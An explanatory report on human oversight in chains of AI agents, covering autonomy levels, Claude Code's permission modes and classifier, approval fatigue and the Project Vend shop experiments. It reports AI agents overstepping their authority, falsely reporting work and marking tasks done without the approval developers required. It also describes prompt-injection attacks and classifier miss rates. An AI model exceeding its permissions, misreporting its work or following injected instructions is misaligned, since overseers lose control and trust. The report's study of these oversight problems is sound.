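Developers can easily end up with one of these chains without choosing it. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) points out that popular multi-agent frameworks, such as AutoGen and LangGraph, don't specify how much autonomy each agent should get or when somebody should step in. It proposes a layer on top of them that allocates autonomy and oversight to each agent.

### How many actions one approval covers

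The numbers here are illustrative unless a source measured them. Suppose a person approves a plan and an orchestrator starts five subagents, each of which starts five more. If each of the 31 agents (1 + 5 + 25) takes 20 actions, one approval covers 620 actions.

| Layers of subagents | Agents | Actions at 20 each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 1 | 6 | 120 |
| 2 | 31 | 620 |
| 3 | 156 | 3,120 |

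Limiting the depth of delegation helps more than limiting each agent's actions. Halving the actions per agent to ten would halve the total of 620, but forbidding the second layer would cut it by about four fifths.

Checking each of the 620 actions for ten seconds would take the person about an hour and three quarters, which helps explain why people prefer to approve the plan. But if each action has a 0.5% chance of being a harmful mistake, the job will contain about three on average, and the chance of at least one is about 96%. The 96% figure assumes that the mistakes are independent. If all 31 agents run on the same model and it has a blind spot, one job may contain no mistakes and the next one dozens.

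Limits can also multiply. If the designer gives each of the 31 agents its own 4,000-euro limit and sets no shared total, the agents can spend 124,000 euros between them.

### How much of the person's intent survives

A longer chain also gives the user's instructions more chances to be lost or distorted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how an orchestrator can summarise the user's task and give a subagent only a partial description of it. The subagent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The tool accepts the call, though the action may have little to do with what the user authorised.

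If each of the four links from the person to the caterer independently preserves the person's intent with probability 0.95, the whole chain preserves it with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) does the same calculation with an assumed 3% loss at each handover, and gets a total loss of 14.1% over five agents and 26.3% over ten.

*The Harness Effect* (2026) measured individual links by scoring how reliably different models delegated to subagents within one company's software. The two best models scored 0.86 and 0.85, two others 0.70 and 0.58, and the fast ones between 0.42 and 0.45. If these scores were probabilities, work passed down through two layers would come out right 74% of the time with the best model and 18% with the worst. The scores measure how well delegation worked in general, not whether a person's intent was preserved. Newer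 models probably do better, but an estimate of 0.95 per link would have been too high for the models tested.

Independence is a strong assumption, since the agents in a chain often share a model and always share a request. If each of the four links still fails 5% of the time, the chain succeeds between 80% of the time, when failures never coincide, and 95% of the time, when they always do. The figure of 81% is therefore close to the worst case, and correlated failures can raise it.

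Failures coincide when they have a common cause. If the person asks for a hotel "near the office" and the company has two offices, every agent running on the same model may pick the same wrong one. The chain as a whole then goes wrong less often than it would if the agents failed independently.

The chain does worse if its links get less reliable further down. An agent that receives a thin summary is more likely to go wrong than one that has read the original request. Suppose the four links preserve the intent with probabilities 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, each conditional on the intent having survived so far. The chain then preserves it only 58% of the time. A developer who tested each agent separately, with full instructions, might measure 0.95 for all four and miss the decline.

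The formula also assumes that no agent recovers a lost intent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that at least one node in a chain verify against an independent source. At the original 0.95 per link, a checker that repairs 80% of the errors that reach it raises the chain's success rate from 81% to 88% if it is placed after the second link, and to 96% if it is placed after the fourth. The 96% assumes that errors can still be repaired by then, which may not be true of a booking. The checker also has to see the original request, or it will miss omissions such as the nut allergy.

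### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that agents carry autonomy certificates, which are digital documents stating the maximum level at which an agent can operate, given its technical specifications (such as its model, prompts and tools) and its environment. Other developers and agents could look up the certificate before working with the agent.

To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case" to an outside body, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company. In the autonomy case, the developer would use evidence to argue that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body would then run its own private tests. If the agent's specifications or environment changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate.

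One reason for certificates is that AI companies' safety frameworks often set thresholds based on whether a system can complete some dangerous task autonomously. An L5 agent that earns money by itself would meet such a threshold. An L4 agent might not if it succeeds only after one click of approval, which in a chain can come from another agent. Yet Feng and colleagues consider the two agents about equally risky.

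Certificates would also help developers decide which agents to put together. Feng and colleagues point out that if every agent is at L1, they all wait for somebody to assign them a task. If every agent is at L5, they may hardly communicate, which makes the system difficult to steer, debug and audit. They expect a mix of levels, or many L2 agents working together, to be more useful. This is sensible advice for getting agents to work together, but it doesn't determine how much the person is involved, because L2 agents can collaborate closely with each other and leave the person out.

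A certificate for one agent therefore leaves a lot open about a chain:

- It doesn't specify whose approval counts. The self-approving and forwarding chains could consist of the same certified agents, since an L4 agent that asks another AI for approval is still at L4.
- It doesn't limit numbers. Each of the 31 agents in the earlier example could hold a valid certificate.
- It may expire when the agent finds a new partner. Feng and colleagues say that a new tool can invalidate a certificate, and calling an unfamiliar agent is much like getting a new tool. An agent that hires caterers' agents as it goes along might need a renewal for each one.

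An outside body could certify an agent on condition that it works only with other certified agents, but the body would then need a combination rule.

### Assisted evaluation

Feng and colleagues propose determining an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation." A user, who may be a person or another AI, is available to help the agent with a set of tasks, and the tester sets a success rate the agent must reach.

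1. The agent first attempts the tasks alone. If it reaches the required rate, it is at L5.
2. If it doesn't, the user helps as an approver would, by answering yes or no. If the agent still fails, the user helps as a consultant in the next round, and so on down the scale.
3. The agent's level is the one that matches the user's role when it finally succeeds.

Finding that an agent is at L1 takes five rounds, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the tester expects.

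The procedure measures how much help an agent needs, whereas a certificate is supposed to limit what the agent does without help. An agent may need help and still act without it. Suppose a booking agent never consults anyone. It books a suitable hotel 40% of the time alone and 90% of the time with a collaborator. If the required rate is 90%, the agent is at L2. If a company then runs it without a collaborator, it will book unsuitable hotels 60% of the time. An evaluation for a certificate would also have to test whether the agent waits when nobody is there to help.

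This is awkward for Feng and colleagues, who argue against inferring autonomy from capability. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) explicitly defines an agent's autonomy by its capability, as the most complex task it can complete from start to finish at a set success rate. The first round of an assisted evaluation is a similar test.

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues score the code that orchestrates an agent for its impact and the oversight it allows, without running the agent. Feng and colleagues accept this as a cheap and safe first look, but object that code doesn't capture how users and agents interact. Reading the code is especially useful for chains because it may show how many subagents an agent can start and whether a request for approval goes to a person or a model. The method can't be used on the hotel's agent, because the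 caller can't read its code.

A tester could also run an assisted evaluation on the whole chain, with the person as the only user. This would produce a level towards the person directly, without a combination rule. It is feasible for the planning agent and its subagents because one operator controls them. The tester would have to simulate the hotel's and caterer's agents, though, and the real ones might behave differently or change the following week.

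### Objections to the scale

Zheng and colleagues criticise the scale because it gives no method for assessing what an agent can do or for weighing the consequences of giving it a particular level. In their own procedure, a company first rates a system's capability, which caps the autonomy it may allow. It then lowers the allowed level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the company should redesign the system. They ran the drilling-data system one level below its cap, with a person approving consequential actions, because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data. The criticism is fair, although Feng and colleagues meant to describe the levels, not to prescribe one.

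Another objection concerns the claim that autonomy is separate from agency, meaning an agent's capacity to carry out actions, which depends on its tools. In Feng and colleagues' example, an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has little agency and a lot of autonomy. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, reply that the two are coupled in practice. People have less chance to correct the errors of a more autonomous agent, so it should have less power to do damage. The two positions are compatible, since a designer can set autonomy and agency separately and still be unwise to set both high.

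Safin and Balta also hold that a system becomes more autonomous when an agent hands a subtask to a subagent instead of a person, even if no individual agent has changed. They apply levels to steps and cases more than to agents. In one of their examples, a public body uses AI to sort incoming documents and email them to the right department. The system is at L5 when the classifier is confident and the document is sent automatically, and at L4 when the classifier isn't confident and a person decides, so a single grade for the system would be wrong for some documents.

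*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) rejects the top of the scale because risks to people grow as users cede more control. Feng and colleagues concede that the risks of L5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They allow exceptions where a person's involvement would make the result worse, for instance because the material is too complex for that person to follow, or where the agent works in a closed environment such as a simulation. A ban on L5 agents would be difficult to apply to chains, because in the self-approving chain every agent is at L4 and the payment still goes out without any person deciding on it.

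## Claude Code: when a person is asked while subagents act

In the self-approving chain, the booking subagent's request for approval stopped at another AI, and in the forwarding chain it reached the person. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have a setting that controls whether such requests reach them, and they can change it during a job. Claude Code reads and edits files, runs commands on the user's computer and connects to the internet. It also decides when to hand a side task to a subagent, so half a dozen agents may end up working on a single request.

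### The six permission modes

Anthropic calls the setting a permission mode. The six modes differ mainly in what Claude Code does without a prompt, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out:

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | The person approves or refuses each action |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing files in the project folder, and simple file commands such as copying | The person approves or refuses |
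| Plan | Reading and research | Edits wait until the person approves a plan |
| Auto | Reading, and editing files in the project folder | A second AI model, the classifier, approves or blocks |
| Don't ask | Reading, and whatever the person has listed in advance | Claude Code refuses it |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | A few actions, such as deleting the home folder, still bring a prompt or a refusal |

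On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is an approver (L4) in manual mode and an observer (L5) in bypass mode. Auto mode is harder to place because most approvals don't come from the user.

Users can add rules on top of a mode. An allow rule lets a particular command run, a deny rule blocks it in every mode, and an ask rule prompts the user even in auto and bypass modes. In don't-ask mode, an ask rule blocks the command instead.

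Until August 2026, sessions started in Manual mode unless the user chose another. Anthropic then made auto mode the starting mode for individual subscribers and small teams (the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans), while Enterprise customers and people who pay by usage stayed in Manual. Since version 2.1.283, auto mode is the starting mode on every plan for sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. There are exceptions:

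- Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, start in Manual.
- Sessions also start in Manual if an administrator has turned auto mode off or the model doesn't support it.
- Scripts that run Claude Code, and programs that developers build on it, start in Manual too.

When a script runs Claude Code, there may be nobody at the screen, so Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the script's author has supplied a way to answer. Developers can write a function that receives these requests and decides by asking a person, applying a fixed rule or consulting another model. Someone using a company's product built on Claude Code may therefore be in "Manual" mode and never see a prompt.

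### What a subagent inherits

A subagent's instructions, its tools and, optionally, its permission mode come from a short text file that the user, a colleague or Claude itself may have written. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains when the mode in that file counts:

| Mode of the main conversation | The subagent's own setting |
|---|---|
| Accept edits, auto, bypass permissions | Claude Code ignores it, and the subagent runs in the main conversation's mode |
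| Plan | The subagent stays in plan mode, though a don't-ask setting turns its prompts into refusals |
| Manual, don't ask | It applies, but a subagent can't get bypass mode this way, and gets auto mode only where that is available |

A subagent with no setting of its own uses the main conversation's mode. The rule for plan mode prevents an agent from avoiding review of its plan by delegating the work.

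The first row means that a cautious setting has no effect in the three most permissive modes. For example, a user in auto mode may want to approve everything done by one subagent that works on the customer database. Setting Manual mode in that subagent's file won't do this. The user has to take tools away from the subagent, or write a rule or a small script that intercepts the relevant commands.

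The last row can surprise users in the opposite way. In a Manual session, where the user has chosen to be asked about every change, a subagent whose file sets "accept edits" still changes project files without asking. Anthropic recommends sharing these files with the team through the project's repository, so a colleague may have given the pre-approval. Claude Code doesn't let a repository's settings file start a user's session in auto mode, but under these rules a subagent file in the same repository can put that subagent in auto mode.

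### How deep the chain can go

By default, Claude Code allows up to three layers of subagents below the main conversation. Agents in the third layer don't get the tool for starting subagents. The user can change the limit, and setting it to 1 stops subagents from starting others.

In most sessions, no more than 20 subagents can run at once, but Claude can start any number over the whole session. If each agent started five subagents, three layers would bring the total to 156 agents, as in the earlier example. The cap would slow that job and might lead Claude to do more of it in the main conversation, but it wouldn't limit the total number of actions that follow from the user's one request.

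### Permission requests and questions

Subagents normally run in the background while the user keeps working. When a subagent needs permission, a prompt with its name appears in the user's main session. The user can approve or refuse that one action, and a refusal doesn't stop the subagent.

An answer that lasts longer than one action, such as permission for the rest of the session, applies to every agent in the session. Granting such permission to a subagent two layers down can therefore loosen the rules for the main agent. The user may also know little about the subagent's task, because the agent above it wrote the instructions and the user sees them only by opening the subagent's transcript.

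Subagents take directions from the agent that launched them, but no message from any agent counts as the user's approval or changes a subagent's permission settings. So in Manual mode, Claude Code behaves like the forwarding chain at every depth, unless a rule or subagent file has approved the action in advance.

Questions work differently from permission requests. Claude has a tool for asking the user to choose between options, such as two ways of fixing a bug. Claude Code removes it from every subagent except forks, which start with a copy of the whole conversation and all of their parent's tools. Anthropic gives no reason, but an ordinary subagent hasn't seen the conversation, so its questions might make little sense to the user, and twenty subagents could easily ask too many.

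A subagent that doesn't know what the user wants can guess, or it can mention the uncertainty in its report. The agent above it may then ask the user, answer the question itself or leave it out of its own report. A question from a second-layer subagent must pass through two other agents before it reaches the user. A request for permission to run a command goes straight to the user, who may therefore have to approve a command without knowing that it carries out a decision they could have made.

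### One file change and one upload

Suppose a user asks Claude to fix a bug on a website's login page. Claude starts a subagent to handle the fix, and that one starts another to find the cause. The second-layer subagent wants to change a line in a file in the project folder and to upload an error log to an outside website. Nobody has written any rules, and the subagents' files set no modes. Here is who decides:

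| Mode of the main conversation | Changing the file | Uploading the log |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The user | The user |
| Accept edits | The user, in advance, by choosing the mode | The user |
| Plan | Nobody yet; the change waits for the user to approve a plan | The classifier, or the user if auto mode is unavailable |
| Auto | The user, in advance, by choosing or keeping the mode | The classifier |
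| Don't ask | Claude Code refuses | Claude Code refuses |
| Bypass permissions | The user, in advance | The user, in advance |

The chain has the same agents and links in every row. The two actions can have different approvers even within one mode, so a single rating for the whole session would be wrong about one of them.

In the auto row, "choosing or keeping the mode" includes users who never thought about the mode, because new installations of Claude Code now start in auto mode by default and show a notice only once. A user who picks accept-edits mode, by contrast, has made a decision about file changes.

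In plan mode, a single prompt lets the user decide whether to approve the plan and how later actions will be approved. The user can approve the plan and continue in auto mode, approve it and check each edit, or send Claude back to planning. A user who chooses auto mode approves the login fix and also accepts the classifier as approver for whatever the subagents do next.

### Auto mode

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's rules to each action, ignoring any allow rule that would permit almost any command. It then allows reading and ordinary edits in the project folder, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way. The user gets a notification and can still approve the action.

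Here the user mostly reviews blocked actions. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In a script with no one to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and Claude continues with the rest of its work.

Claude Code has a special rule for commands that would delete something like the user's whole home folder. In a terminal, it shows the user a prompt with a two-minute countdown and refuses the command if nobody answers. At level 6 of the 1978 scale, the computer also waits for a limited time, but it goes ahead with the action if nobody responds.

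*How the classifier checks subagents.* It does this at three points:

1. Before a subagent starts, it reviews the description of the task.
2. While the subagent works, it reviews the same kinds of actions as in the main conversation.
3. When the subagent finishes, it reviews the work and the final report before the agent above reads that report.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the reason for the first check. Inside a subagent, the delegating agent's instructions take the place of the user's message, so anything in them looks as if the user had authorised it. The classifier can therefore recognise instructions that came from the agent rather than the user only at the moment of delegation. The check is a direct attempt to deal with the zone-of-indifference problem that Tomašev and colleagues describe.

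The final review exists because a subagent given a harmless task may then read a web page containing an attacker's instructions. If the classifier finds a problem at this stage, the report still goes to the agent above, with a security warning at the top. When the report comes from a subagent in the second layer, the warning goes to another subagent, so the user learns of it only if that subagent and then the main agent pass it on.

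*Whether the classifier is independent.* The classifier is Claude Sonnet 5 by default, whichever model the agent uses, so in many sessions the two models differ. Anthropic designed the classifier to see the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A planning agent that approves its own subagent's hotel choice lacks this separation. The classifier and the agent may still share blind spots because Anthropic trained both.

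In tests run by Anthropic or on its behalf, the classifier missed about 6% to 17% of dangerous actions, depending on the version and the test cases. At launch, it mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. The company still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers depend on.

### OpenAI's Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar arrangement. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists subagents, sandboxing (which limits what a command can reach) and Auto-review among Codex's features. Auto-review is the counterpart of Claude Code's auto mode, and Full Access mode resembles Claude Code's bypass permissions.

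Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a comparison by Trajectory Labs, a testing firm Anthropic hired. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with an attacker's instructions planted in content the agent would read. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of the attacks succeeded in Full Access and 5.8% in Auto-review. Against the Claude models, an average of 0.09% succeeded in bypass mode and none in auto mode.

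Auto-review therefore stopped about 70% of the attacks that would have worked on Codex. The gap between the two products comes mostly from the underlying models, because the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks before any review. Anthropic paid for the test, which used versions from July 2026, and OpenAI has since released a new Auto-review.

### How people used Claude Code while Manual was the default

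Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how much freedom people give AI agents. It draws on millions of interactions, some from Claude Code and some from other companies' agents that use Anthropic's models. For Claude Code, the researchers measured turns, which run from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

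| Measure | Earlier, or for new users | Later, or for experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Length that one turn in a thousand exceeds | Under 25 minutes (late September 2025) | Over 45 minutes (early January 2026) |
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, so the growth was in the most ambitious uses. The growth was smooth, whereas the researchers would have expected a jump with each release if better models were the only cause. They concluded that people were letting existing models do more. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, possibly because the number of users doubled in a month and because people went back from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

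Experienced users approved fewer individual actions and interrupted more often. Anthropic interprets this as a switch from checking each step to watching and stepping in, which is plausible, but other explanations fit too. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who dislike giving an agent freedom may also stop using it long before their 750th session, which would raise the auto-approval rate among those who stay even if no individual changed. An interruption shows that the user was watching at that moment, but in the roughly 91% of turns without one, the user may have been watching closely or not at all.

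Claude also stopped by itself. On the most complex tasks it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

These stops are a useful form of oversight, but delegation reduces it because most subagents don't have the tool for asking the user. The main agent can still stop and ask, but only about the information it has. Auto mode weakens this oversight further by encouraging Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions.

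In the data on other companies' agents, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, since the model that sorted the data sometimes recorded a person's involvement when there was none. Anthropic also couldn't link separate requests into sessions, so the data don't show which actions came from a subagent or how far down a chain of delegation they were.

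### What subagents do to turn length

Parallel subagents shorten turns, as mentioned earlier, but how much depends on whether Claude waits for them. Take a job that consists of four pieces of 30 minutes each:

| Arrangement | Length of the turn | Total work by agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude does the pieces one after another | 120 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Four subagents work in parallel and Claude waits | About 30 minutes | 120 minutes |
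| Four subagents work in the background and Claude doesn't wait | Perhaps a minute, then short turns as reports arrive | 120 minutes |

The third arrangement is now the default in ordinary sessions. Claude starts the subagents, tells the user, and stops, then receives each result in a later turn. By the study's definition, the first turn ends when Claude stops, even though four agents are still changing files.

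The same arrangement could also distort the interruption rate. Short turns that begin when a subagent reports back add to the number of turns, but users have little reason to interrupt them, so the rate would fall even if users were just as attentive. Counting the total minutes that agents work between human decisions would avoid both problems, but it would require logs that link each subagent to the request that started it.

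### Newer figures

In the February study, users had to choose auto-approval, whereas auto mode is now the default. Later data from Anthropic show that many users had already moved away from Manual mode before the default changed. In mid-2026, 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command (a command to the operating system). About half of active terminal users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed practically any command, because they permitted every program in a common programming language.

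The share of users with such a rule was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. A rating based on Claude Code's official default in June 2026 would have been L4, but a quarter of its sessions began at L5. People used Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, according to Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026.

### Approval fatigue

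Users have a reason for giving up on prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the original default asked about every file change and shell command, so nobody could start a large task and walk away. Those who keep answering may develop approval fatigue and click yes by reflex. The approval step then still appears in the settings and logs, but the person is no longer deciding anything.

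Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% when Anthropic launched auto mode. The high rate alone is weak evidence that users approve without reading, since most of the actions are harmless and should be approved. Users reject 39% of plans, which is stronger evidence. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because it is dangerous, but they must at least have read it.

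For an Anthropic test, a research firm hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They refused the command 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands regardless of session length.

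From these figures it is possible to work out what the two would have achieved together:

| | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Testers alone | 143 |
| Classifier alone | 937 |
| Either of them | 943 |

Adding a person to the classifier would have stopped six more commands, since the testers caught about 5% of the 116 that the classifier let through.

The comparison is unfair to people, partly because the testers were working on someone else's project and had nothing to lose. A programmer whose own database is at stake would probably look harder. Anthropic also had a product decision to defend. The company reports a similar pattern in real use, where serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Those percentages cover only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and another AI model judged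 the harm.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that the user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned approval prompts off, often because the alternative was answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

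If attention runs out, asking more often can make people less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds this in a model of tired reviewers, where the safest policy is to ask about only some actions. Anthropic's figures allow a rough check. Suppose a session has 100 actions and a dangerous one near the end. A system that asks about everything reaches the dangerous action after more than 50 prompts, when people catch about 5%. A system that asks only about the 20 actions it considers riskiest would present the dangerous one early enough for people to catch about 17%, but if it fails to ask about that action, no one can catch it. The selective system is therefore safer if it picks out the dangerous action more than 5/17 of the time, or about 29%, which is a low bar.

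Subagents make the fatigue worse because their prompts all go to the same person. If one agent produces ten prompts an hour, six working in parallel produce sixty, so the user passes the 50-prompt mark in less than an hour.

One obvious remedy is to let users write rules beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared this with approving each action and with automated review, using a simulated agent that went beyond what the user had asked for. According to the summary by Salerno, Gao and colleagues in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), the 113 participants' own rules blocked less of the overreach than either alternative, and people explicitly approved most of the excessive actions when the agent asked.

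Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Participants judged a request partly by its risk, whether it fitted the task and how well they knew the agent. The researchers advise tool makers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. That is a good argument against systems that learn to stop asking a user who always says yes. The researchers also recommend showing whether an action is reversible and letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single step.

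Attackers may exploit the problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. In a chain of agents, the summary a person sees may come from an agent several links away from the one that acts.

The evidence favours asking the user for a few decisions on matters they understand, such as a plan, a budget or a production change, over prompting them for every command. It also makes "a person approves this link" an incomplete rating, because a rater would want to know how many other requests the same person received that day and how often they refused.

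### Failures that users report

Oversight after the fact is the usual alternative to prompts, and it works only if people notice what went wrong. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied this from the users' side. They collected 163,487 posts made in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to find reports of an agent handling a task in a way its user hadn't expected. They excluded cases where the agent simply couldn't do the task, such as failing to fix a bug.

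The search found 4,367 posts describing such failures. Nearly half came from the Claude user community, one of the two largest in the sample. The researchers sorted the failures into 23 categories in seven groups, including agents exceeding their authority, giving false accounts of what they had done, and using up time and money without making progress. When checked against human judgement, the language model missed about a third of the failures, so the real number is probably higher. These numbers don't show how common failures are, since people post about unusual and annoying events.

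Mittal and colleagues therefore also gave 73 experienced users descriptions of concrete failures and asked which ones they had met, how serious each was and how easy it would be to notice. Participants rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice. These are opinions about scenarios, not measurements of what people overlook. They still give reason to worry about relying on logs and reports afterwards, particularly in a chain where each agent summarises the work of the one below.

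*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer wanted. In about a tenth of these episodes, the agent took actions beyond the scope of the request. Some agents kept marking tasks as done without the approval the developer had explicitly required, even after repeated complaints.

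Running on without making progress was among the agent failures that survey participants had met most often, and researchers have studied it least. A subagent can easily fail this way in the background while its user does something else. A step limit would help, and Claude Code lets the author of a subagent's file set one. When the subagent reaches the limit, the agent above it receives the unfinished work and can let the subagent continue without asking the user.

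## Project Vend: an AI manager approving an AI shopkeeper

In Claude Code's auto mode, an AI gives most approvals, and in the self-approving chain the planning agent approves the hotel. A company might argue that a chain with an AI approver deserves a lower autonomy rating because its agents can't act without permission. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses, tried an AI approver in a small office shop and openly reported its mistakes.

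### One agent in charge

In the first half of 2025, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* recounts how Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack. The shop lost money. Employees talked Claudius into giving out discount codes, and it sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. When someone pointed out that a staff discount was odd in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but brought them back within days.

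### Adding a manager

For the second phase, which Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes, the companies switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, gave Claudius better tools, and put a second agent above it as chief executive. This manager, Seymour Cash, ran on the same underlying model. It set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval. The chain looked like this:

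```
People at Anthropic and Andon Labs    set up the shop, step in when it goes wrong
       |
Seymour Cash (AI manager)             sets targets, grants or refuses requests
       |
Claudius (AI shopkeeper)              sets prices, serves customers, finds suppliers
       |
People at Andon Labs                  make the purchases, restock the fridge
       |
Wholesalers
```

A third agent, Clothius, designed T-shirts and other merchandise on a side branch.

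People still did a lot in this chain. Anthropic withheld a payment interface from Claudius so that it had to check with a person before buying anything. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven vending machines at several companies, shows why human checks were useful. Some customers set up a Slack profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a person handled the final step of every purchase. A human reviewer also stopped an agent from emailing MIT to license language-processing algorithms for a customer who claimed to have a million dollars.

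People at Andon Labs had to approve purchases from suppliers, but not prices, discounts or store credit. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit.

The approval points in the shop with a manager were therefore roughly these:

| Decision | Who approved it |
|---|---|
| Buying stock | A person |
| Discounts and store credit | Seymour, an AI |
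| Refunds | Seymour, though staff at Andon Labs paid them out by hand |
| Everyday prices | Nobody, within Seymour's rule of at least a 50% margin |

Under Feng and colleagues' levels, the shop's user is often a customer who wants the lowest possible price, but the staff running the experiment are the people whose control matters. Relative to the staff, the shop was at L4 for purchases and L5 for discounts.

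### What the manager granted and refused

Seymour refused over a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently and granted about eight times as many, or about 89% of the total. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

Anthropic gives no starting numbers for these changes, so we can't tell whether the shop became more or less generous overall. The changes could cancel out, as an invented example shows. If every item cost $10 and the usual discount were 20%, cutting the number of discounts from 100 to 20 would save 80 × $2 = $160, and a rise in refunds from 8 to 24 would cost an extra 16 × $10 = $160.

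The 11% refusal rate is also hard to interpret by itself. Claudius was asking for favours for customers, some of whom were trying to trick it, so someone would have to review the requests and judge how many deserved a refusal.

Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, although the shop still couldn't reliably make a profit on its most popular items. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to new tools and to a procedure that made Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Customers had also begun to tire of asking for deals. Because these changes coincided with the manager's arrival, the profit figures can't isolate its effect, and Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of the manager.

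### Why the manager was weak

Anthropic explains that Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which makes sense because they were the same model. An employee offered a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Seymour both liked the idea, so Seymour's approval added little to Claudius's own. Seymour cancelled the deal after another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts.

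The two agents could also make each other worse. They sometimes chatted all night, sending increasingly ecstatic messages about "eternal transcendence". Andon Labs noticed that agents' language was most grandiose when they wrote to each other. In one message, Seymour made an arithmetic error that ordinary code would have avoided. It gave the shop's revenue as $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and the remaining gap as $12,287.25, about $64 too low.

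The Wall Street Journal tested both versions of the shop in its newsroom in late 2025. Its reporter Joanna Stern wrote, in an article that To Vima republished, that the manager, Seymour, at first stopped the free promotions and Claudius began rejecting requests for lower prices. Then a colleague produced forged board minutes suspending Seymour's power to approve things. Claudius told Seymour, who accepted this after some discussion, and everything in the machine was free again.

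Seymour got its information from Claudius, the agent it was supervising. A different model might have been more suspicious, but it would still have needed a way to verify the board's decision without relying on Claudius. Seymour could, for example, have asked Andon Labs whether the board existed.

Andon Labs ran one deployment for months with two operating agents under a manager and never saw either agent overrule or sidestep the manager's decisions. The approval step worked as designed, but what the manager approved caused problems.

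### Shops and cafés in 2026

Andon Labs has since expanded to a store in San Francisco and a café in Sweden. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a lead agent in each that works as a "mechanical CEO", with subagents for procurement, customer messages and logistics. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said there were no human decision-makers, and doubted that people could run the vending machine much better. But Andon Labs formally employs the store's workers and guarantees their pay.

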